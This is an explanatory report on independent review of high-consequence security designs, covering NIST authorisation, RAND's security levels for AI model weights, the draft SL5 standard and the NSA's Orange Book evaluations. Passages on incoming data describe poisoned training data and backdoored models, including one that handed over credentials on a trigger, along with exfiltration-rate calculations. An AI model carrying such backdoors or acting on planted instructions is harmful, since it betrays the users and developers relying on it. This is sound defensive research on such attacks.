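# Standing independent review of security architectures for high-consequence computing systems

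## What standing independent review of a security design means

In standing independent review, people outside an organisation examine the security design of one of its computing systems and keep the authority to re-examine it after giving their first opinion. Governments have set up versions of this for defence networks, encryption products and, in Britain, one foreign supplier of telecoms equipment. It now also comes up in discussions of advanced AI, where developers largely judge their own defences and hold files that a hostile state might want to steal.

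The reviewers examine the security architecture, which is the overall design by which a system protects itself, including its boundaries, connections, trusted parties, people and suppliers. Engineers can often compare such a design with others that have held up in service, but sometimes they cannot, and the system has to go into operation anyway. A design, or part of one, is unresolved when nobody has shown that it is adequate against the stated attacker and no accepted test exists that would show it. The definition includes the attacker because the same design may be settled against a burglar but unresolved against a foreign intelligence service.

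### Two offices and an encrypted link

Suppose an organisation has two offices that exchange confidential files over a leased line, with an encryption device at each end. It meets all its written requirements, which call for an approved algorithm, new keys every month, software updates within a week of release, and a log of everyone who administers the devices.

Two matters remain open. Both devices run the same software, so one flaw could expose both ends. RAND (2024), an American research institute, notes in its study of AI model theft that researchers reported 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on for encryption. Attackers reportedly exploited one OpenSSL bug, Heartbleed, for months before its disclosure in 2014. RAND concludes that one should expect capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any given time. The organisation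 cannot install updates for such flaws until its supplier learns of them.

The link itself is the other open matter. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but it doesn't stop an intruder inside the second office from sending properly encrypted requests to the first. Whoever wrote the list took for granted the design choice of whether to join the offices at all and how far the first should trust the second.

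Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place. Every system has some, and the owner can often estimate it roughly, for example from how many laptops staff lose each year and how many of those have encrypted disks. Nobody can estimate it for the link, because it depends on flaws that a foreign state may know about and keep secret. A named official or body must still decide whether the link may operate. This formal decision to let a system operate with its residual risk is called authorisation. A conditional authorisation sets a time limit, restricts the scope or requires further work, and it lapses or comes up for review if the organisation does not meet those conditions. For the link, it might last one year and exclude the most sensitive files.

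### What auditors, testers and investigators can find out

An auditor compares the link with the list to check whether the organisation did what the requirements say. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the rules for assessing most federal systems, and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, reproduces them in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. Under these rules, assessors determine whether safeguards work as intended and produce the desired outcome "with respect to meeting established security and privacy requirements". An assessor who follows that wording will catch the month in which nobody changed the keys, but the missing requirement about the second office is outside the assessment's scope. An outside firm that does this work, usually paid by the company it audits, is called a third-party assessor.

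Penetration testers attack the link with the owner's permission. They can prove that a route in exists by using it, but if they fail, they have shown only that this team found none with the time and tools it had. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints RAND's scale of attackers, whose top level covers operations comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Taking "years" as two, that is about five thousand times the labour of five testers working for four weeks, not counting the attacker's access to state infrastructure. Testing can overlap with design review, though. For the middle of its five security levels, RAND recommends an elite outside team with access to design and code, and such a team can criticise the plan as well as break the product.

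Investigators can establish how an intruder crossed from the second office to the first and which device failed, but only after somebody has noticed the break-in. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before they are discovered. Many of its national security interviewees also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known break-ins is therefore weak evidence that the link is secure.

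Internal sign-off is a decision by the organisation's own managers that they are willing to run the link. In self-certification, an operator's staff go further and declare that their system meets a standard. The managers may well know the system better than any outsider, but they also tend to share the designers' assumptions, including the one about the second office.

Reviewers of the design start with the attacker and ask whether the whole arrangement would hold. They ask why the offices need a permanent connection, what an intruder in one office would gain in the other, and what happens when the shared software fails. Like the testers, they cannot prove that no foreign state knows of a flaw in the devices. They offer only an opinion, but it concerns choices that are available whether or not such a flaw exists, such as adding a second device from a different maker or using a connection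 that carries files in only one direction. Its value depends on the reviewers' competence and on whether anyone has to act on it.

### Standing, and independent of whom

A review body is standing if it has a continuing mandate to review designs and to return to them. In practice, this means it can reopen a review on its own initiative. If the supplier rewrites the devices' software two years after the review, a standing body can call the design back, whereas a panel convened for one report no longer exists. A panel that the operator invites back every year is not standing, because the operator can stop inviting it.

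A review can be continuous without being independent. NIST's rules, as FedRAMP reproduces them, require continuous monitoring of a system, with repeated assessments, but the monitored organisation largely runs that process itself. Unless someone above it sets the details, the organisation chooses what to measure, how often, and who receives the results.

A review body is independent when its appointments, funding and technical judgement do not depend on the organisation it reviews. A body can be independent in one of these respects but not the others, so readers learn little from the word "independent" alone in a charter.

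Appointment covers who picks the members and who can remove them. A defence minister might name the reviewers of a network that a private contractor runs, without giving the contractor a say. But the ministry is the network's main user, wants it working by spring, and can replace a member who objects. Whether these reviewers count as independent depends on whether the reviewed organisation includes the ministry, and a charter that names only the contractor defines that organisation too narrowly.

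Funding is awkward when the state runs a review body but the company under review pays for it. Huawei, for example, paid for the British centre that evaluated its equipment. The source of the money probably matters less than who can withhold it. The company can't bargain over a sum fixed by statute, but if the two sides renegotiate every year, it can push for a lower payment after a harsh finding without mentioning the finding.

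Technical judgement is the hardest of these to guarantee, because no statute can confer it. A reviewer appointed and paid by the state may still use the developer's test tools, rely on its engineers to explain the system, and end up repeating its reasoning. AI security seems prone to this. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and another 4 had experience at such organisations. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but the numbers suggest that much of the expertise is in these companies. A review body may need to recruit these people to follow a developer's technical argument, even though they may remain loyal to the companies they came from.

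### How US federal agencies authorise their systems

Federal systems ordinarily follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). After some preparation, staff categorise the system by the harm a failure could do. They then select and implement controls, which are individual safeguards such as access rules or logging. An assessor checks the controls, an official authorises the system, and monitoring follows. NIST's guidelines extend to national security systems only if the officials with authority over those systems agree.

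Suppose that a federal agency owns the two offices. Its first step is to rate the link's impact. If it rates the link as low-impact, the standard set of controls includes neither an independent assessor nor a penetration test, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a listing of NIST's catalogue of controls. The set includes an independent assessor from the moderate rating up, and a penetration test only at the high rating. A risk assessment guides how independent the testers have to be, according to grokify's *CA*, a copy of NIST's text on these controls. The agency selects the assessor, and the official who will later decide on the system, or that official's representative, approves the assessment plan before the work begins.

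The authorising official makes the decision. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as someone with authority to assume responsibility for running a system "at an acceptable level of risk". Under NIST's control on authorisation, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, the official explicitly accepts risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as to the agency. At CMS, which runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the agency's own chief information officer accepts this risk.

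Under the same control, authorising officials either oversee the budget for the systems or are responsible for the mission the systems support. If the official deciding about the link refuses it, the offices go on using couriers, the money spent on the devices looks wasted, and her programme slips this quarter. If she accepts the risk and a foreign service reads the files, the loss may be discovered years later or never, and part of it will fall on people outside the agency. She therefore has an incentive to accept the risk, even if she is honest. This is an inference from her position, not evidence of how often officials accept too much risk.

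The arrangement has real advantages. Someone who knows the mission can judge how much harm a delay would do, and the control makes the official accountable for the risk as well as responsible for it. According to revolveruk30's *800-137*, a set of unofficial notes on the framework, the official must not also own the system. Monitoring should also keep the official informed after the decision, which NIST calls ongoing authorisation in passages quoted by Rise8. An unresolved design poses a specific difficulty, because the official must accept a risk that nobody has been able to size, based on a report about whether the controls meet the requirements.

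### Model weights and RAND's five levels

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND in 2024 estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's internal layout, but may be able to work this out from the weights.

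Nobody can undo such a theft. If a key to the encrypted link leaks, the two offices can change it, which makes the stolen key useless for new traffic. But stolen weights keep working without the developer, who cannot recall them or stop the thief from sharing copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI systems, pointed out that the new holder can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. An investigation after the theft may help protect the next model, but not the stolen one.

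The executives who decide how well to protect weights are in roughly the same position as the federal official. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo grants that AI companies have strong reasons to guard their intellectual property, but argues that they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company that invests heavily in security when its rivals do not also loses ground to them. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, is arguing for a large government programme, and describes these incentives without measuring how much they reduce security spending.

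That study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. The table condenses the attacker descriptions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker | Comparable effort | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
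| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion |

RAND says a system at any of the four lower levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them, which comes close to describing an unresolved design. RAND's experts also disagreed more about the upper levels. Their opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against anyone to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offered its lists of measures for calibration, said they were neither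 a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level, and parts of it remain open.

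## Unresolved designs in model weight security

A body reviewing model weight security today would have one published design for SL5 to examine. Thiergart and colleagues released it as version 0.1 in March 2026, posted it as a preprint in May and updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. The design is for data centres that should be ready in 2028 or 2029, and it assumes an attacker who can spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The body would have to decide whether, and on what conditions, a company may keep its most capable model in such a data centre, even though the designers list questions they cannot answer.

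### The authors and the first version

The designers belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has about 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers, government representatives and security engineers. The group wants American AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, describes Thiergart as the founder and chief executive of a security laboratory, and says that more than 100 specialists have contributed, some of them from the US intelligence community.

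The companies that would have to meet the standard helped to write it. They know better than anyone how large-scale training works, and a standard written without them might be unusable. But a review body can't treat this standard as an outsider's view of how much security is enough.

Building a shielded facility or adding a feature to a chip takes longer than three to six months, so Version 0.1 covers only work on facilities, hardware and staff that has to start years ahead. Its 43 controls are additions to NIST's catalogue. An SL5 site would need many more, so nobody can certify a whole site against Version 0.1. Later versions are meant to map the missing controls from existing rules, such as the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. The work on SL3 is much further along. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes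 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that companies could put them in place within 6 to 12 months, and an assessor can check a site against each one.

### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The outer part of the design is the SL5 Network, which holds everything a company uses to develop, train and run its protected models. It is air-gapped, so no network connection links it to the outside world. It is housed in "Red Zones", which follow the construction rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell. Wireless devices are banned, as are windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding stops equipment from leaking information through its radio emissions. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorised people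 must be present at all times.

The Weight Enclaves inside this network are the only places where a system may work on the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot program interactively inside an enclave. They work in the wider SL5 Network, where they send requests to the enclave and receive results. Experiments in the wider network, including those written by the protected models, run on confined machines. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, and Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even if every attempt to detect a thief fails.

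A network without public components cannot serve customers over the internet, so the design fits a company's internal use of its strongest models. MATS also describes the aim as protecting core internal operations.

An air gap reduces the ways an attacker can reach a system but does not eliminate them, because training data still has to be brought in, staff leave the site each day, and other companies make the chips. Nevo's list of attack routes includes digital access to air-gapped networks and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's emissions.

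The main uncertainties in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* concern these crossings. Published research could answer much of what is unknown about chips and hostile data, but questions about vetting, building inspection and long-distance encryption depend heavily on information that governments keep secret. How fast data may leave an enclave is mostly a choice about acceptable risk.

### What research could settle

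Accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running a model. Each one sits in an ordinary computer, its host, which gives it work. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that close their memory to the host, encrypt the traffic between chips, reject unsigned code and prove their identity before they receive anything sensitive. An attacker who took over the host would then still be unable to read the weights.

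Nobody knows whether chips with all these features will be on sale in time. Chip makers must settle the features before a design goes to the factory, and most of the evidence is in their unpublished product plans. A review body could ask to see these plans under a confidentiality agreement.

It is also unclear whether the chips can enforce safe behaviour during real work. A compromised host might send an accelerator a series of small signed operations that are each harmless but together leak the weights when run in a particular order. One proposed defence is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. Another is for developers to merge many operations into larger blocks and verify each block. It is not known whether either method is practical for training, everyday use of the model or research into its inner workings. AI companies could find out by running their own training code under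 these restrictions, measuring the lost speed and having a red team look for leaks. Some of this may already be under way, since MATS reports that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies. Anthropic has published design principles for running a finished model on hardware that keeps data confidential during processing, but these are not test results, and training is a different workload.

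Buyers can test a sample of chips before accepting delivery, as the standard requires. These tests can show that memory isolation works as specified, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody altered the design during manufacture. The authors concede that a backdoor planted at that stage could bypass every other protection.

Hostile content in incoming data is the harder research problem. A web page, piece of code or image may plant a hidden behaviour in a model trained on it, or trick a model into misusing its access. Under the standard, all outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software screens it there, lets clean data through and quarantines the rest, and staff then review all or a sample of the quarantined items. Defence networks do a similar job with cross-domain solutions, which are devices or systems that pass data between networks of different classification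 under controlled rules. NIST notes that the stronger kinds are generally not available off the shelf, and an AI company would need a filter that also recognises attacks in ordinary-looking prose.

Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Experiments on tampered models are consistent with this. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a freely available Alibaba model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it handed over project credentials. The researchers thought that almost nothing companies run today would detect this. In a controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02%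 of a model's parameters. These results show that a hidden change can be small and inexpensive, but they bear on the staging area only indirectly, because both teams tampered with models and did not try to get poisoned data past a screening system.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. The check confirms that a file is the one its publisher released, which is useful for downloaded software and models. It is of little use for millions of web pages written by unknown people.

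To settle the matter, researchers would need a detector that keeps working against attackers who know its design and can adapt to it. Universities and AI companies can build candidates and run public contests to break them, though a contest has the same limit as a penetration test. The paper also lists how to test or certify such detectors as an open question, so the staging area is an unresolved design. As a partial remedy, the standard requires companies to record which version of the detector screened which data so that a better version can rescreen it, though by then the company may have trained a model on the data.

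### What governments know

A company can ask its staff about their debts, travel and foreign contacts, but it cannot check the answers against intelligence files. The private scheme in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Staff disclose their background on a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It repeats the check every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The June wording of the control also includes a second path, a formal partnership in which government investigators do the vetting. The Task Force considers this path stronger, but it needs the government's participation and perhaps a new law.

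Nobody outside government can estimate how many people working for a foreign service would pass the private check and fail the official one. An agency could put a sample of consenting employees through both and compare the results. The companies would supply their files, but the government holds the decisive evidence, including what counterintelligence officers know about attempts to recruit AI staff. The comparison would still miss anyone who deceives both sets of investigators.

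The scheme also raises two unresolved legal questions: whether the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow companies to monitor staff as closely as it requires, and how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argues against barring foreign talent. For decades, firms with export-controlled technology have used written plans to control which foreign employees can access it, and AI companies could adapt these plans. The plans limit what a disloyal employee could reach, but identifying that employee still depends on vetting.

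The standard partly compensates by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest vetting level. This protects against a single traitor, but is weaker if a foreign service recruits both people or if one approves whatever the other proposes.

Facility inspection raises a similar problem. Under the construction rules that Thiergart and colleagues borrowed, a government official accredits each room. In their version, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does so, and, like the federal authorising official, has a reason to approve. They ask in their appendix whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

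Government accreditors could answer this by re-inspecting, without warning, a number of rooms that companies have already approved and counting the serious defects. They also have records of what usually goes wrong in such rooms, which companies lack. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, and inspectors in those sectors may have useful comparisons. Emissions are harder to assess, because a re-inspection can only apply a known test. The standard relies on a 1992 US government memorandum, cited from an online archive of amateur electronics, and does not settle how much shielding each rack of equipment needs. Intelligence agencies would need to assess how far foreign services have improved their listening equipment since 1992.

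### The link between two sites

Suppose a company has enclaves at two sites several hundred kilometres apart. The SL5 Network may extend over both. Where a cable leaves a site, the company must place two encryptors from different suppliers in series, so that an eavesdropper has to defeat both. Once traffic from an enclave leaves the Red Zone, it must also travel in protected lines, such as hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Such lines are feasible between neighbouring buildings but seem impractical over hundreds of kilometres.

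The SL5 Task Force's June text keeps the ban on direct network connections between the enclaves. If one site needs to send the other more data than the outbound cap allows, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. The task force does not know whether the ban is necessary, because it is uncertain whether any long-distance connection can be secure against the strongest states, even with several approved encryptors in a row.

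A hypothetical calculation shows why a second encryptor may add less than it seems to. Let each device have a probability of 0.01 of failing in a given year, where failing means that the attacker can read what it was supposed to protect. If the failures are independent, both devices fail with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 years. Now let a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that defeats both together. The shared cause alone has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, which is about 0.00008. The total is roughly 0.001, about eleven times the first result, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third encryptor with the same weakness would hardly change it.

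Using different suppliers reduces the risk that both devices fail together, but the suppliers may still use the same cryptographic library, buy chips from the same factory or follow the same faulty specification. The company may also let one team manage the keys for both devices. The calculation also overstates the design's security because it assumes failures are accidental, whereas a state that wants the traffic will try to break both devices at once.

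The 0.01 and the tenth are illustrative, and no public data would supply real values. A reviewer could identify what the two devices have in common from their source code and parts lists, which the suppliers hold. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which evaluates encryption equipment for classified use, may know of flaws that the suppliers do not. Reviewers cannot ask foreign intelligence services which flaws they have found. The design also leaves open whether the commercial certification it requires is strong enough, or whether the link needs devices certified by the NSA itself, which are normally available only to the government and its contractors. If the NSA told a review body that a particular pair was unsuitable, the body could reject it without learning why. A favourable answer would be less useful, because it would cover only the flaws the agency knows about.

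Each added encryptor is also another device that can fail. Encryptors should block all traffic when they malfunction, so adding more will take the link down more often, and how to provide spares is still unresolved. As in the case of the two offices, an intruder at one end can still misuse the link.

### How fast data may leave

The cap on outbound traffic relies on the size of the weights. A thief must copy out a very large file, whereas researchers mostly need short answers. Thiergart and colleagues require the cap but give no number for it.

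The weights of a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, total 8 × 10^12 bits. The table shows how long it would take to copy them at three possible caps, and how many words each cap leaves for ordinary work, assuming six bytes per word and no other traffic.

| Cap on outbound data | Copying all the weights | Plain text per second | Sending a one-gigabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
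| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 20,000 words | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2 million words | 80 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 200 million words | Under a second |

With outgoing data capped at 1 Mbit/s, a few hundred researchers could read the model's answers without noticing the limit. If the company ran 10,000 copies of the model as automated researchers, each could send out only two words a second. Suggested ways to save capacity include deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave and moving data-heavy work inside it. Moving work inside would put more code close to the weights, and staff must test and sign all of that code first.

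Whether 93 days is long enough depends on the thief's methods and access. A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. One who used a tenth of it would need about two and a half years, which is still within the time that, according to RAND, advanced groups often go undetected. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, and finish in half the time. If ten enclaves held the same model and the thief had access to all of them, he could take a different tenth from each and finish in nine days at 1 Mbit/s per enclave, so a cap that is strict enough for one enclave may be too loose for a company with many.

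Some valuable secrets are small enough to pass under any cap on outgoing data. A description of a new training method, for example, might fill only a few pages. To protect such secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting where the complete method is kept and who may see it. The model's permitted answers are also a risk, because a thief who collects enough of them can train an imitation. Nevo also lists this technique, called distillation, among the attack routes.

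Developers know the size of their models and could measure how much outbound traffic their work needs. Researchers can measure how far weights can be compressed before the model becomes useless. With those results, a review body could draw up a table like the one above for a real site, but it would still have to choose a row. That choice depends on two judgements that experts can inform but no test can settle: how long a stolen model would remain dangerous, and how much delay to legitimate research is worth accepting to slow a theft.

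The cap also conflicts with joint training, because two sites that train one model together have to exchange updates to its parameters, often many times a day. In the simplest arrangement, one full update is as large as the hypothetical model itself, so sending it takes 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s or 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. An intruder who controlled the sending end of a link fast enough for joint training could therefore steal the whole model in minutes, however good the encryptors were. A courier who brings one drive a day matches a link of about 93 Mbit/s, which is ample for sending a finished model to a second site but far too slow for updates every few minutes.

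Thiergart and colleagues ask for training methods that could work within these limits. Sites might compress their updates or exchange them less often, and researchers could measure how much that slows learning. Without such a method, a company that wants SL5 would have to train each model at a single site with enough land and power for all its chips, or persuade whoever authorises the system to accept a faster link. To be ready by 2028, the company has to choose its sites now, before anyone has shown whether two of them can train a model together safely.

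## Evaluating a design before use: NSA products and nuclear weapon software

A company choosing sites for an SL5 data centre would gain most from reviewers who can object before it starts building. From 1981 the US government kept a permanent staff at the National Security Agency for this kind of review. They studied the designs of commercial computer products, often while the vendors could still change them, and published a rating for each product that passed. The Air Force requires people independent of the developer to do a related check on software that controls nuclear weapons.

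### Why the NSA began to evaluate commercial computers

Until the late 1960s, defence agencies processed classified data on computers in locked vaults, one batch of work at a time. Then they began buying machines that many people could use at once from remote terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally had to keep a mission secret. By 1970 it wanted to handle classified missions on its new mainframes while people without security clearances were logged in.

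Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that a Defense Science Board task force told the military in 1970 that nobody knew how to build such a system. Two years later, another panel proposed a small core of software that would check every attempt to reach information, protect itself from tampering and be simple enough to analyse completely. Engineers came to call this core a security kernel. The Air Force tried to add one to Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, but the project lost its funding in 1976. Lipner wrote an early study of the airlift command's problem for MITRE, a government research contractor, and later reviewed the Orange Book before publication.

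In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the Defense Department's strategy. Instead of paying contractors to build secure systems, it would publish criteria and evaluate whatever commercial vendors chose to build. In January 1981 the director of the NSA was made responsible for the department's computer security, and that year the department opened a Computer Security Center at the agency, later renamed the National Computer Security Center. Walker had also considered placing the centre at NIST, a civilian agency. Colonel Roger Schell, who had led the Air Force's work on kernels, became the centre's deputy director.

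### What each class required

In August 1983 the centre published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The criteria rest on a distinction between discretionary controls, which let users decide who may open their files, and mandatory controls, which the system enforces whatever the users want. Under mandatory controls, a program that has read secret data cannot write it to a file that an uncleared person can open.

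Each class includes the requirements of the one below it. The last column is the sum of Lipner's yearly evaluation counts, including repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Logins and discretionary controls, which may treat users as groups | 1 |
| C2 | Identification of each person, a log of security events, and clearing of storage before reuse | 32 |
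| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | A modular design, a formal model of the security policy, a search for covert channels, and penetration tests | 6 |
| B3 | A protected core that is as small and simple as possible, with real-time alarms | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical evidence that the design specification matches the policy model | 4 |

A covert channel is a way to leak information through something that two programs share. A program with access to secrets might create and delete a file in a pattern that an uncleared user's program can detect. Even A1 required proof only about the design. Drafts of the book had included a higher class, A2, for products whose source code also matched the specification, but the published version treated this as a future possibility.

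Evaluators applied the criteria to a product without considering where it would be used. They could have rated the computers in either of the two offices joined by the encrypted link, but not the decision to join the offices. A rating also did not authorise anyone to operate the product with classified data. Other officials decided whether to allow that at each site, using the evaluation as evidence.

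### From proposal to rating

Under the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, as they stood in 1998, a vendor that wanted a B1 rating for its next operating system first sent the NSA a proposal. The company had to be American and financially stable, and it had to show that customers wanted the product. The NSA had too few evaluators to take every product, so its staff checked these market claims alongside the technical ones. If they accepted the proposal, a small team assessed the product and reported within three weeks on what the vendor still had to do.

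The vendor then prepared with expert advice. The NSA assigned advisers, typically two, to products that used new technology, had high priority for defence or had a large potential market. A B1 vendor usually had to hire a consultant instead. The advice could cover the design, which the vendor could still change. Preparation ended with a review of 7 to 10 days, in which about five evaluators questioned the developers and sampled the design documents and test plans. The centre wanted this review to take place about eight months before the product's release. A vendor that was still not ready after a second review had to submit a new proposal.

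If the review went well, the two sides signed an evaluation agreement and the vendor froze the product's configuration. The vendor's developers trained the evaluation team for two or three weeks. The team then compared the design with every requirement for the class and wrote an initial assessment, typically of 100 to 200 pages. Ten years earlier, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), the team examined the design mainly from documents, and the vendor did not have to finalise it until the formal evaluation that followed. By 1998, therefore, a vendor who wanted help with a major design choice had to get it at the advice stage, although the evaluators could still demand repairs to faults that the advisers had missed.

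In the formal evaluation, the team tested the product at the vendor's site, using mostly the vendor's tests and adding some of its own. At B2 and above, the team also read source code and tried to break in, and at A1 it checked the mathematical arguments. The centre then published a final report and put the product on its Evaluated Products List.

The rating covered only one version. Since vendors released new versions faster than the NSA could evaluate them, the centre created a rating maintenance phase. An NSA-trained employee of the vendor analysed every change and recorded why it did not weaken security. An NSA evaluator audited these records at least once for each new version that the vendor wanted rated. If anyone found a mistake in the original evaluation, the vendor had to correct it. The centre could therefore return to a design for years, but the vendor did much of the later analysis,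 and the centre usually returned when there was a new release.

### The Technical Review Board

The evaluators had to defend their work before the Technical Review Board, which advised the head of the NSA division that ran the evaluations. Board members were among the most senior specialists in the programme and were usually evaluators themselves. Academics, other NSA staff and people from elsewhere in the federal government could also serve if they knew the evaluations thoroughly and had no explicit conflict of interest with the vendors.

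The board met at fixed points in each evaluation. After the design analysis, the team had to show the board that it understood the product and that the design supported the proposed rating. Before testing, the team had to defend its test plan. For products proposed for B1 or lower, the board usually combined these two reviews in one meeting. It met again after the tests to hear the results and decide whether the team had done enough to justify the rating. During rating maintenance, the vendor explained to the board why its changes left the rating intact.

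The board could recommend that a product move forward, that the team first meet certain requirements, or that everyone return for another session. NSA managers made the final decision. If they decided to terminate an evaluation, the vendor could appeal only to more senior managers at the agency, who had seven days to reply.

The board's main task was to check the evaluators' reasoning and keep it consistent across products. Consistency mattered to competing vendors because two teams could interpret the same requirement differently. In two early evaluations, competing products received different ratings. A draft of the Orange Book had named RACF, IBM's add-on for controlling access to its mainframes, as a C2 candidate, and IBM expected that rating. In 1984 RACF received only C1. People discussing the result at the time attributed it mainly to RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained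 no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, but the competing product, ACF2, had it and received C2 at about the same time.

The NSA chose the evaluators and the government paid for their work, so a vendor could not punish them for a poor rating. Their technical judgement was less independent of the vendor, whose developers trained them and wrote the documents they read. The vendor's security analyst could also join the evaluation team as a full member. During rating maintenance, the National Computer Security Center required the NSA's contact person for a product to represent the vendor's point of view in technical discussions.

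### What the programme produced

The centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, about five a year on average, though 28 of them came in 1994 and 1995. Of the 76, 60 were at C2 or B1 and 15 at B2 or higher. The founders regarded B1 as a training stage for mandatory controls and thought vendors would soon move on to the higher classes. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

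The centre negotiated each evaluation's schedule with the vendor, so there was no standard length. Neither its procedures nor Lipner's history gives an average length or the amount that vendors spent. Training alone took 10 to 24 person-weeks, because the five to eight people who usually did the design analysis each trained for two or three weeks before they started judging the product. Vendors meanwhile hired staff or contractors to write design documents that their own developers did not need.

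Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, took on the greater expense of aiming for the highest class, A1. It developed a security kernel for its VAX computers that would run several operating systems on one machine and keep them apart. Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 and never put the kernel on sale. Lipner, who later co-wrote a paper on the project's lessons, attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. No major vendor attempted one of the high classes again. IBM had already given its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a consulting company that Walker had founded.

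### Why the scheme ended

Digital's cancellation was a market failure. Neither government agencies nor commercial customers bought enough high-security systems to cover development costs, and export controls on B3 and A1 products prevented sales to foreign buyers. A better board could not have changed that. In 1987 a national committee tried to create demand by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors did submit more products, mostly at C2 and B1. But the policy gave agencies no reason to buy anything stronger, and no vendor began work on a new product for B2 or above.

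The criteria also had faults. Mandatory controls suited a Pentagon centre where programmers with Secret clearances built models for analysts who used Top Secret data. They worked badly for electronic mail, where people constantly move information between levels. In a naval experiment, a message system with strict mandatory controls was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical argument for the system's security. The Orange Book also assumed that its readers shared its drafters' experience. Examples of real systems were cut from the final text, so evaluators had to work out for themselves what phrases such as "named objects" covered.

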